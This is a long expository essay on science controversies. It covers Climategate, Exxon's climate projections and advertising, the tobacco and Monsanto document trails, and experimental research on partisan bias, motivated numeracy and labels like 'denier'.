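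The most quoted message dates from 16 November 1999. Phil Jones, a senior climatologist at the unit, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" on some temperature series to "hide the decline". He was preparing a graph of the past thousand years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. Thermometer records go back only to about 1850, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from tree rings and other natural records. For tree rings, they use the years that also have thermometer readings to work out a formula that converts ring measurements into temperatures, then apply it to older wood.

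One of Jones's three series came from his colleague Keith Briffa. Its tree-ring temperatures followed thermometer readings closely until about 1960, then fell while the readings rose, according to The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest' by report*. Jones cut the series off at that point and continued the line with thermometer readings. "Mike" was the American climatologist Michael Mann, whose 1998 graph in *Nature* also included thermometer readings, but as a separate line.

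Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote in the *Washington Post* that scientists had manipulated data to hide a decline in global temperatures. Temperatures had not declined. When Jones wrote his message, 1998 was the hottest year on record.

But the graph did have a serious fault. If these trees failed to register the warmth after 1960, they may also have failed to register warmth in the Middle Ages, and a reader needs to know that before accepting that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in a thousand years. Russell and colleagues did not object to cutting the data or joining the series, but they called the graph misleading because it did not disclose the cut or make the join clear. Briffa had published a paper on the problem in 1998, so specialists knew about it, but people who saw only the cover of the report had no way to know.

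In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann about two papers he wanted to keep out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!" One was by Patrick Michaels and the economist Ross McKitrick, who argued that economic growth around weather stations explained more than half of the measured warming on land. Two drafts of the IPCC's 2007 report omitted the paper, but the final version included it. Russell and colleagues found that Jones shared responsibility for the text with many others and had not behaved improperly, which is a generous finding given that he had stated his intention to keep the paper out.

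They also tested the temperature record. They downloaded station data from the original sources, calculated the trend, and found that it changed little whichever stations they used and whether or not the readings were adjusted. Richard Muller, who had publicly condemned the "hide the decline" graph, reached the same result in 2011 with a much larger set of stations.

None of the well-known messages shows a scientist privately doubting that humans were warming the climate. Kevin Trenberth, an American climatologist, wrote in 2009 that it was a "travesty" that researchers could not account for the recent lack of warming. He was complaining about poor measurements of where the heat was going, as he had in a journal that year. Briffa urged a colleague not to "over egg the pudding" in a discussion of how strongly the IPCC should word its claims about the past 1,300 years.

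### Requests for data

The e-mails are much stronger evidence of secrecy. Britain's Freedom of Information Act came into force in January 2005. A month later Jones told Mann that if two of his critics heard about the act, he thought he would "delete the file rather than send to anyone". In May 2008 he asked Mann to delete e-mails about the IPCC report, days after a critic named David Holland requested such correspondence. In December he wrote that he had deleted "loads of emails" about two months earlier.

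The unit was unhelpful even with simple requests. The first person to make a formal request asked for a list of the weather stations used in its temperature record. The university directed him to two large public databases, which were useless without the list. It promised him the list after he appealed, and sent it about six months later, after a further reminder. In late July 2009 about 60 requests arrived in five days. Many were based on a template, and one still contained the instruction to "insert 5 or so countries". Russell and colleagues thought the unit's earlier refusals had helped to provoke this campaign.

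The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) faults the University of East Anglia for supporting an apparent "culture of non-disclosure". Britain's Deputy Information Commissioner indicated that there might have been a breach of the Freedom of Information Act, but that it was too late to prosecute. Russell and colleagues found a "clear incitement" to delete e-mails, but no evidence of an attempt to delete any that had already been requested. Critics disputed the latter finding because of the timing of Holland's request.

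According to the university, more than 95 percent of the raw station data had been public for years, so people could have checked Jones's result without his help. His refusal to help them made him look as though he had something to hide.

### What the inquiries examined

| Inquiry (2010) | Subject | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, March | Data sharing, information requests, alleged dishonesty | The science of global warming |
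| Oxburgh panel, April | Honesty of 11 of the unit's papers | Whether the papers were correct |
| Russell review, July | Conduct of the unit's scientists | Validity of their science |
| Penn State, two stages | Mann's conduct | The unit's own record-keeping |

None of the inquiries found that scientists had fabricated data. Scholars and Rogues (2010), a blog sympathetic to the scientists, notes that one found a lack of openness about data and methods. Times Higher Education's *Review finds no ‘malpractice’ by UEA climate scientists* reports that Lord Oxburgh's panel thought the unit could have used better statistical techniques.

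Sceptics called the inquiries a whitewash. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, Montford objected that they were hurried and that the unit had been allowed to suggest which papers Oxburgh should read. Both objections have some merit. Russell's team also interviewed hardly anyone outside the university, which had paid for the review. But these weaknesses matter more for the question of who deleted what than for the temperature record, which other groups had reproduced from public data.

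Some commentators who were not sceptics also criticised Jones. Monbiot, who had called for Jones to resign, wrote in *Filth and Fury* (2010) that on balance he had been wrong and that Jones should keep his job, "but only just". Roger Pielke Jr. told reporters that the e-mails did not change the fundamentals of the science but had ended the idea that people could "blindly trust one authoritative group" (Eco-Business, *British panel clears scientists*). The university later began hiring staff to put more than 20 years of data in one place (Carbon Brief, *'Time to move on'*, 2011).

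### Public trust after the leak

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared two national surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in autumn 2008 and one of 1,001 people around New Year 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who trusted scientists for information about it fell from 83 to 74 percent. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and scientists remained the most trusted source.

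The two surveys were more than a year apart, and the e-mails came out only about a month before the second. In October 2009, before the leak, the Pew Research Center reported that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming had fallen from 71 to 57 percent since April 2008. Pew asked a different question, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the e-mails cannot have caused that earlier fall. Leiserowitz and colleagues acknowledge that other factors probably contributed.

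Jon Krosnick, a Stanford political scientist, found that the e-mails had little effect on public opinion. In his June 2010 poll, only 9 percent of Americans both knew about them and thought they showed that climate scientists were untrustworthy. He attributed the dip in belief in global warming to the weather. In an interview with Big Think, he noted that 2008 had been a cooler year and that 2009 had brought the fewest storms since 1997. He argued that people who already distrusted scientists relied on what they could see.

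In 2012, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal instead attributed much of the decline to rising unemployment during the recession. A study by Robert Brulle and colleagues, published the same year, covered opinion from 2002 to 2010. It found that the economy had an effect, that politicians' statements and votes had a larger one, and that extreme weather had no clear effect. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz followed the same people from 2008 to 2011. They found little evidence that people became more doubtful where the local economy had suffered more, and stronger evidence that politicians influenced opinion. The e-mails may have affected opinion partly through politicians, who often quoted them.

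The leak probably did more damage among people who followed it closely. Maibach, Witte and Wilson, in *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, found that weather presenters who had followed the story rated their trust in climate scientists at 2.8, against 3.2 for those who had not. Some of that gap may predate the leak, because doubters had more reason to follow the story. The share of all Americans who thought global warming was happening had returned to 70 percent by September 2012, although the gap between the parties remained wide.

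### Exxon's forecasts and its advertisements

Exxon began studying the greenhouse effect in the 1970s, and in 1979 it equipped an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea. Journalists found many of the company's memos in 2015. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, January 2023) collected every known projection that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and scored them with the same two tests that Hausfather and colleagues had used on academic projections.

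Between 63 and 83 percent of Exxon's projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they projected 0.20 degrees of warming per decade. Their average skill score was 0.72, about the same as the 0.69 of the academic projections. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

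Some of these projections came from outside researchers whose work Exxon's scientists had passed on to managers. The scores therefore show only that Exxon's own experts agreed with other scientists, not that the company was ahead of them. That is enough to test the charge of denial, which depends on what the company had been told.

The company's public statements were very different from its internal documents. In October 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier, although the main surface temperature records showed that it was warmer. A newspaper advertisement in 2000 called the science "unsettled", and another in 2004 said that uncertainties still limited any judgement about the human role in recent warming. In 2017 Supran and Oreskes classified 187 of the company's documents. Among those that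 took a position, about 80 percent of the internal documents accepted that warming was real and human-caused, while 81 percent of the advertisements expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this kind of classification, to criticise the 2017 study. She objected that many of the advertisements came from Mobil before it merged with Exxon in 1999, so the study had partly compared one company's research with another company's publicity. Her objection to the percentages is fair, but it does not apply to Raymond's speech or to the advertisements ExxonMobil published after the merger.

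Documents from industry groups provide more direct evidence of an intent to spread doubt. In 1995 scientists advising the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group to which Exxon belonged, wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", and that contrarian theories were unconvincing. The coalition left the passage on the contrarians out of the version it distributed. In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, which included an Exxon lobbyist, drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens "recognize uncertainties in climate science".

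When the 2023 paper appeared, ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It quoted a New York judge who had found in 2019 that its staff were committed to doing their jobs rigorously. But that case was about whether the company had misled investors over the future cost of carbon rules, and the judge wrote that his decision did not absolve it of responsibility for climate change. A better defence is that Exxon's scientists published in journals and helped to write IPCC reports, so the company did not keep the research secret. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran answers that the company's public statements exaggerated uncertainties and contradicted its own data.

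The charge of denial is therefore well supported against the company in the years around 2000, but weaker against Raymond personally, who may have believed the sceptics he echoed. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil, sponsored the study, but this matters little because the study's scores can be checked against public temperature records.

### The tobacco strategy

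Historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this method to the cigarette companies in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. Besides denying the danger, they set up a research committee, paid for genuine studies of other possible causes of cancer, told journalists that fairness required covering both sides, and called for more research whenever new evidence appeared. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for decades.

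Oreskes and Conway found that some of the same people later disputed climate science. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had distributed $45 million in research grants for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later attacked climate research. Oreskes and Conway argue that Seitz and his colleagues, who had worked on weapons during the Cold War, were driven less by money than by the belief that environmental regulation was a step towards socialism. If so, these men may have believed much of what they said, even though it suited companies that knew it was wrong.

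Critics dispute the book's account of individuals. William Nierenberg, another founder of the institute, chaired a 1983 Academy report on carbon dioxide. Oreskes and Conway say the report played down the problem. His son and two co-authors went through the archives and argued that it reflected the views of the whole committee.

### The Monsanto papers

In 2017, lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancer released thousands of pages of Monsanto's internal documents. In one e-mail, a Monsanto scientist suggested that, to save money, company staff would write a new paper and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names". He said this was how the company had handled "Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000", a review that found no health risk to humans from Roundup.

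The journal did not retract the review for another eight years. Oreskes and Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, asked it to do so in July 2025, and the retraction appeared that November. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that other papers had cited the review 614 times. The editor, Martin van den Berg, objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being named as authors, and that its conclusion on cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. The notice also raised the possibility of undisclosed payment, according to Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar who writes about the food industry.

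Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the paper's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. But thanking someone for "discussions" does not tell readers that he wrote part of the text. New York Medical College, where the lead author worked, said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of ghost-writing. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, argues that the journal should reverse the retraction.

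The retraction should change a reader's view of glyphosate only a little. Suppose she thought there was a 20 percent chance that it causes cancer, then lowered that to 10 percent after reading the review. Once she learns who wrote the review, she should return to about 20 percent, or slightly above, because a company with strong evidence has less need to hide its role in presenting that evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency told reporters that its new assessment would not rely on the retracted paper and that it reviews more than 6,000 studies, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

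A 2003 message from the Monsanto toxicologist Donna Farmer bears more directly on safety. She told a colleague that he could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because "we have not done the necessary testing on the formulation". Her message supports critics who said regulators knew far more about pure glyphosate than about the product farmers spray, though missing tests are not evidence of harm.

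The same litigation produced awkward evidence about the other side. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's 2015 panel on glyphosate, testified that he had known of unpublished data from the large study of American pesticide users that showed no link with lymphoma. He agreed that the data would have made the classification less likely. IARC considers only published research, so he broke no rule. Soon after the decision, Christopher Portier, a scientist who advised the panel but had no vote, signed a contract with a law firm suing Monsanto. He had earned at least $160,000 by 2017. These facts are good reasons to check IARC's reasoning, but they do not prove it wrong, just as the ghost-writing does not prove the regulators wrong.

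### Oil money and the anti-nuclear movement

Supporters of nuclear power make a similar accusation against its opponents. In 1969 Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave about $200,000 to help David Brower start Friends of the Earth, which became one of the leading anti-nuclear groups. Brower had just left the Sierra Club, partly because it had accepted a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon in California. Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club took about $25 million from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy. The money was for its campaign against coal, but by then the club opposed nuclear power too, and gas competes with both.

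The payments were real, but there is little evidence that they bought opposition to nuclear power. Anderson supported many environmental causes. Atlantic Richfield owned a nuclear fuel manufacturer at the time and ran part of the government's plutonium works at Hanford, so it stood to lose from an anti-nuclear campaign. Brower opposed Diablo Canyon before the gift. No known letter or memo like the petroleum institute's plan shows an oil company setting out to stop reactors by funding environmentalists.

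In May 2006 Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, accidentally sent out an unfinished press statement on the subject. In a sentence about Chernobyl, the writer had left the placeholder "fill in alarmist and armageddonist factoid here". A spokesman said that a colleague had been joking. He may well have been, and readers who accept an innocent explanation of Jones's "trick" have reason to consider this one too. Still, the placeholder suggests that the writer wanted a frightening number before he had one.

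### How far a motive can be generalised

Companies and campaigns often look for people who already agree with them. Paying such a person does not make him insincere, and many who share his view receive nothing. The two Russian physicists who bet $10,000 on cooling probably believed in it, whatever the petroleum institute was planning. Nic Lewis based his low estimates of climate sensitivity on public data, and other researchers could challenge them only by examining his method. Jones's conduct is no evidence against thousands of climate scientists who never wrote to him, and Monsanto's ghost-writing does not discredit the publicly funded rat trials.

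The documents are most useful for judging the size of a risk when the writer admits something he would rather not be true. Exxon's forecasts are persuasive because an oil company had no interest in exaggerating warming. A document that merely shows a wish to win the argument, like Jones's message about the peer-review literature, is not evidence about the climate.

Documents are also harder to get from private campaign groups, which seldom face the court orders that force companies to hand over files or the public-records laws that cover state universities. The lack of a Greenpeace archive to match Monsanto's is therefore not evidence that Greenpeace behaved better. Public records from universities have revealed industry funding on both sides of the GMO dispute. In 2015 the *New York Times* used e-mails from public universities to report that Monsanto had given $25,000 to support the public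 outreach of Kevin Folta, a Florida plant scientist who defended GM crops, and that organic food companies had funded the work of Charles Benbrook, a critic of GM crops at Washington State University.

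## Experiments on partisan bias and on the labels themselves

Most people who doubt climate science or distrust GM food are not paid for their views and leave no archive for lawyers to search, so researchers have to use surveys or experiments to find out why they think as they do. Dan Kahan, who criticised the gateway belief model, has spent much of his career arguing that the most common explanation, ignorance, is wrong, at least for climate change.

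### Kahan's theory of cultural cognition

Kahan's theory is that people judge evidence to suit their group. He describes people's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists respect authority and dislike interference with business, so they tend to play down environmental dangers, which invite regulation. Egalitarian communitarians blame industry for inequality and readily believe that industry is dangerous.

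According to Kahan, this way of thinking serves the individual well. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither can affect the climate by changing their mind. But when many people think this way, society is slow to agree on the facts, which harms everyone.

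In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested the theory on 1,500 American adults. They described an invented scientist with excellent credentials, varied only his opinion at random, and asked whether he was a knowledgeable and credible expert. When he called climate change an established risk, individualistic participants were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian ones to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian participants were over 50 points less likely to accept him. Participants also favoured scientists who agreed with them about nuclear waste and about laws that let people carry concealed guns.

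If people count only those who agree with them as experts, both sides can sincerely believe that they are following the science. Judging experts this way is not always irrational. Someone with good reason to think the world is warming also has good reason to doubt a professor who denies it, just as most people would doubt an astronomer who said the sun went round the earth. The experiment shows that prior views strongly affect who counts as an expert, but not whether those views were reasonable.

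### Knowledge and polarisation

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether ignorance explains people's lack of concern about climate change. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and gave them a basic science quiz and a set of mathematical problems. If ignorance were the explanation, people with higher scores should have worried more, but they worried very slightly less. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, the ability to work with numbers.

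Values made a much larger difference. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with test scores among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the groups was widest among the people who scored highest. The gap over nuclear power also widened with test scores.

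The climate gap is already more than four points wide, and these small correlations imply that it widens by roughly one point between low and high scorers. So the survey is strong evidence that science lessons alone would not end the dispute, but much weaker evidence that knowledge increases disagreement. It also measured everyone only once, so it cannot show that learning more science changed anybody's opinion.

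Other surveys have found the same pattern. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2017 that the gap between American liberals and conservatives on climate change and stem cell research was wider among the better educated, but they found little sign of this for GM food. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy on attitudes* (2020) found the same widening on immigration. Despite this wider gap, highly educated people are less likely overall to reject the climate consensus, according to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, although political ideology is the strongest predictor of their views on climate.

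### The failed replications of motivated numeracy

Kahan's explanation for the widening gap was that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their side. He, Ellen Peters and two colleagues tested this "motivated numeracy" in an experiment with 1,111 Americans, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. Participants had to interpret a small table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version of the task:

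| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The table supports gun control, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities that had it. A quick look suggests the opposite, because crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without it. Kahan's team also reversed the labels for some participants and told others that the same numbers came from a test of a skin cream.

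Numerate participants did much better than less numerate ones on the skin cream question. On gun control, the researchers reported that numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics. Participants with low numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and highly numerate participants were about 45 points more likely.

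Many journalists and researchers cited this result as evidence that clever people are the most biased, but it has replicated poorly. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, by Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman, reported an early failure to replicate it. Kahan complained to them that their study differed from his in sample size and in the range of participants' numeracy and political views. Gelman (2018) published the complaint on his statistics blog in a post titled *Dan Kahan tells this story*.

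Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a test to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as Kahan, from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each participant saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and the extra bias that Kahan had reported among them was almost exactly zero in this study. On gun control, Kahan's original subject, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half.

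Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The success was an Australian experiment on climate change. Their own five topics did not include climate, nuclear power or GM food, a gap that *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) partly fills. In two British samples of 556 and 1,198 people, participants interpreted invented data on carbon rules in line with their existing attitudes, and more numerate participants were no more likely to do so.

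How to classify these studies is open to argument. Tintarev and three colleagues tested 746 western Europeans on immigration policy. They said they had reproduced the numeracy effect but found no greater polarisation among the numerate, and Stagnaro and colleagues count their study as a failure. The philosophers' critique *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) argues that the behaviour Kahan describes is selective effort, which is different from bending evidence to fit a conclusion. On his account, numerate people check the table carefully when the quick answer is unwelcome and stop early when they like it.

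The bias is well supported but modest, and it varies with the subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* gave 1,114 Americans the same kind of table on masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the experiment described in *Contested science*, only 11.9 percent of participants became more extreme after they read evidence about climate change. Little evidence now supports the idea that intelligence makes the bias worse. Educated partisans may differ more just because they follow politics more closely and know what their party thinks.

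### Is denial mainly a habit of the right?

Ditto, Liu and colleagues found in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* that, among 951 visitors to a psychology website, Americans of both parties believed the other side was more biased. They then investigated whether either side was right.

The journalist Chris Mooney made the popular case against conservatives. *The Republican War on Science* (2005) blamed the Republican Party's alliance with industry and religious groups, and *The Republican Brain* (2012) added a psychological explanation. Mooney relied heavily on the work of John Jost, a psychologist at New York University. In 2003 Jost and colleagues combined 88 samples from 12 countries and found that conservatives scored higher on dogmatism and on the need for order and firm answers. People with those traits might well resist unwelcome science, but a general trait is only indirect evidence of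 how someone will treat a particular study.

In a 2018 study, Anthony Washburn and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago gave people a table of results that either supported or contradicted their views on an issue such as carbon emissions. They then explained the correct reading and asked whether participants trusted it. Liberals and conservatives were similarly likely to misread unwelcome tables and to reject the correct reading afterwards.

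Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with 18,815 American participants, in which people judged two versions of the same information that differed only in which side they favoured. The average bias was a correlation of 0.245, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that chance could easily produce. Individual studies ranged from no bias to a correlation of about 0.7, and only four were about environmental policy. Unpublished studies found about half as much bias as published ones, so the true average is probably lower. They also showed no significant difference between the two sides.

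Jonathan Baron and Jost replied in *False Equivalence* that the researchers behind those experiments had wanted to demonstrate bias in general and had therefore chosen subjects and materials unlikely to show a difference between left and right. They also denied that the experiments measured irrational bias, since a person with good evidence for a view should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. Ditto and colleagues answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered many of the central issues in American politics and gave both sides a fair test.

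Baron and Jost are right that these experiments give little evidence about accuracy. If liberals and conservatives discount unwelcome studies by the same amount, conservatives will still make more mistakes on a question where the evidence favours liberals. Climate denial can therefore be concentrated on the right, as it is in the United States, even if both sides are equally biased.

### GM food and nuclear power as test cases

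People who think the left also denies science usually cite GM food and nuclear power, because left-leaning environmental groups led the opposition to both. If only conservatives rejected unwelcome science, liberals would be more likely than conservatives to accept the scientific view on these subjects, but if each side rejected science that threatened its values, liberals would be less likely to accept it.

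GM food fits neither prediction. The Pew Research Center found in 2016 that 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health than other food. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and two colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans for *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013). Support for free markets strongly predicted rejection of climate science, but political outlook did not predict opposition to GM food. People who tended to believe conspiracy theories were more likely to reject both. So Greenpeace's campaign is not good evidence of what ordinary liberals think, since they are about as likely as conservatives to doubt GM food.

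In Pew's 2025 survey, 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats favoured more nuclear plants, but that question is about policy, so it is a poor measure of denial. A better test is an experiment by Erik Nisbet, Kathryn Cooper and Kelly Garrett, published in 2015. They gave about 1,500 Americans scientific passages likely to annoy conservatives (on climate change and evolution) or liberals (on nuclear power and fracking). Both groups trusted scientists less after reading the unwelcome passages, and the conservatives reacted more strongly. The gap may reflect a difference in temperament, or the fact that American politicians were fighting much harder over climate than over nuclear power.

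International data support the political explanation. In 2018, Matthew Hornsey, an Australian psychologist, and colleagues compared the United States with 24 other countries and found that the link between conservatism and climate scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States. If conservative psychology were enough to produce climate scepticism, the link should be about as strong in other countries.

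### What opponents of GM food know

Ignorance explains opposition to GM food better than it explains views on climate change. For *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach of the University of Colorado and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false quiz on science and genetics. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the quiz but rated their own understanding higher. Samples in France and Germany gave similar results, as did a study of attitudes to gene therapy. The pattern did not appear for climate change, where views depend much more on politics.

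The finding applies only to the most extreme opponents, who are a minority. The quiz covered genetics but not seed prices or resistant weeds, so an opponent who cared mainly about corporate power could score badly and still be well informed about his own objection. People who pick the end of one rating scale may tend to pick the end of the next, which could explain some of the overconfidence but not the low quiz scores. Professional campaigners against GM crops are a different group, and the study does not show how much they know.

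### The growing partisan gap on climate

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and about two fifths of Republicans thought so, and in 2018 the figures were 82 and 34 percent. The gap widened mostly because of Democrats, whose share rose roughly twice as much as the Republican share fell.

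Deborah Guber, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). She found that party had come to make more difference to how much people worried about global warming than to how much they worried about other environmental problems. People generally worried about polluted rivers whichever party they supported.

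This history is hard to reconcile with a fixed conservative resistance to science, since the temperaments Jost describes presumably existed in 1997 too, whereas the parties' positions have changed since then. As late as 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, campaigned for a cap on carbon emissions. His party then turned against the idea, and research on opinion after Climategate found that politicians' statements and votes affected what the public believed.

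National averages have changed much less than the averages within each party. The share of Americans who said the effects of global warming had begun was 60 percent in 2018 and 63 percent in 2025. That year, a record 48 percent told Gallup they expected global warming to pose a serious threat in their lifetime. The long public quarrel has sorted believers and doubters into different parties without causing a general collapse of belief in warming.

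### Do dire messages backfire?

People who accuse campaigners of alarmism often add that frightening messages put the public off. The usual evidence is *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended either with disaster or with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the disastrous ending increased scepticism about warming. In another experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos. Those given the just-world sentences became more sceptical.

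Feinberg and Willer suggested that warnings of a catastrophe that strikes innocent children contradict the belief that people get what they deserve, so some people protect the belief by rejecting the warnings. The idea is reasonable, but the experiments had only about 22 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Messages about climate change usually shift beliefs by a tenth of that or less.

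A far larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2024. Madalina Vlasceanu, then at New York University, and an international team tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One kind described the consequences of warming in a way meant to provoke fear and other negative emotions. It raised the proportion of people willing to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message did. But people who saw it did less of a dull online task that earned trees for a planting charity. No message got people to do more of the task. Other messages produced the largest gains in belief and policy support, of 2 to 3 points.

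So a dire message can win attention and shares without prompting much action, though there is little sign that it makes most people doubt the science. Research on health warnings gives somewhat more support for using fear. A 2015 meta-analysis led by Melanie Tannenbaum, with more than 27,000 participants, found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, and by more when they included advice on what to do. But someone who reads about melting ice sheets has no remedy comparable to quitting smoking after a cancer warning.

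All these experiments measured responses within minutes. None tested what happens after the date given in a frightening forecast has passed, which is what charges of alarmism are usually about.

### What the labels do

There is even less evidence on the words "denier" and "alarmist". Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman reviewed the use of such labels in 2015 and argued that they polarise the debate, but most of the research they drew on analysed texts, not readers' reactions. Kahan's theory also predicts polarisation, because if a word turns an opinion about carbon dioxide into a sign of which group a person belongs to, changing that opinion becomes disloyal. A proper test would give people the same argument with and without the label, then measure the views of both the accused and the onlookers. No well-known study has done this with a large sample.

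Experiments on related questions give mixed answers. In 2014 Ashley Anderson and colleagues had 1,183 Americans read a neutral blog post about nanotechnology, followed by either civil or insulting comments. The insults did not change the average view of the risk, but they pushed apart the risk views of people who had started out with different levels of support for the technology. In 2016 the psychologist Michael Wood found that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it any less. If "denier" has similar effects, it may harden opponents' views without discrediting them.

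Scientists who worry about being called alarmists may lose less credibility by speaking out than they fear. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by an invented climate scientist. His credibility held up when he described the dangers of warming, and even when he urged strong action on carbon emissions. Of the six versions, only the one in which he called for more nuclear power plants lowered his credibility.

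## Environmentalists who changed their minds, and the ecomodernists

A single message rarely changes anyone's opinion by much, so a famous campaigner who publicly changes sides attracts attention. Supporters of nuclear power and GM crops often cite such people as proof that the opposition was wrong. Converts can describe how their old allies worked and what persuaded them to leave, but their conversion doesn't make the studies they cite any better or worse.

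### Brand, Monbiot and Lynas

Stewart Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the American counterculture. In *Environmental Heresies*, a May 2005 essay in MIT Technology Review, he predicted that within ten years mainstream environmentalists would reverse their views on population growth, cities, genetic engineering and nuclear power. He called nuclear power the "only technology ready to fill the gap" left by efficiency and renewables. He cited United Nations figures showing that birth rates were falling almost everywhere. He also cited the higher yields and lower chemical use of GM crops, and said leading biologists had told him privately that they were not much worried about them.

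The population figures were sound, but Brand's claim about chemicals held only for insect-resistant crops. His case for nuclear power has weakened as solar power has become cheap. By 2015 Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club still opposed both nuclear power and GM crops, so his forecast failed for both. He had also warned that one more accident like Chernobyl could make the taboo on nuclear power permanent.

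The next big accident, at Fukushima, had the opposite effect on the columnist George Monbiot. He had once opposed nuclear power but had called himself "nuclear-neutral" since 2009, according to Green's *George Monbiot's nuclear mistakes* (2011). Five days after the tsunami, in *Atomised* (2011), he wrote "I have not gone nuclear" and listed conditions for dropping his opposition, including a known site and a known price for burying the waste. Five days later, in *Why Fukushima Made Me Stop Worrying and Love Nuclear Power*, he announced, "I now support the technology," without saying that anyone had met the conditions.

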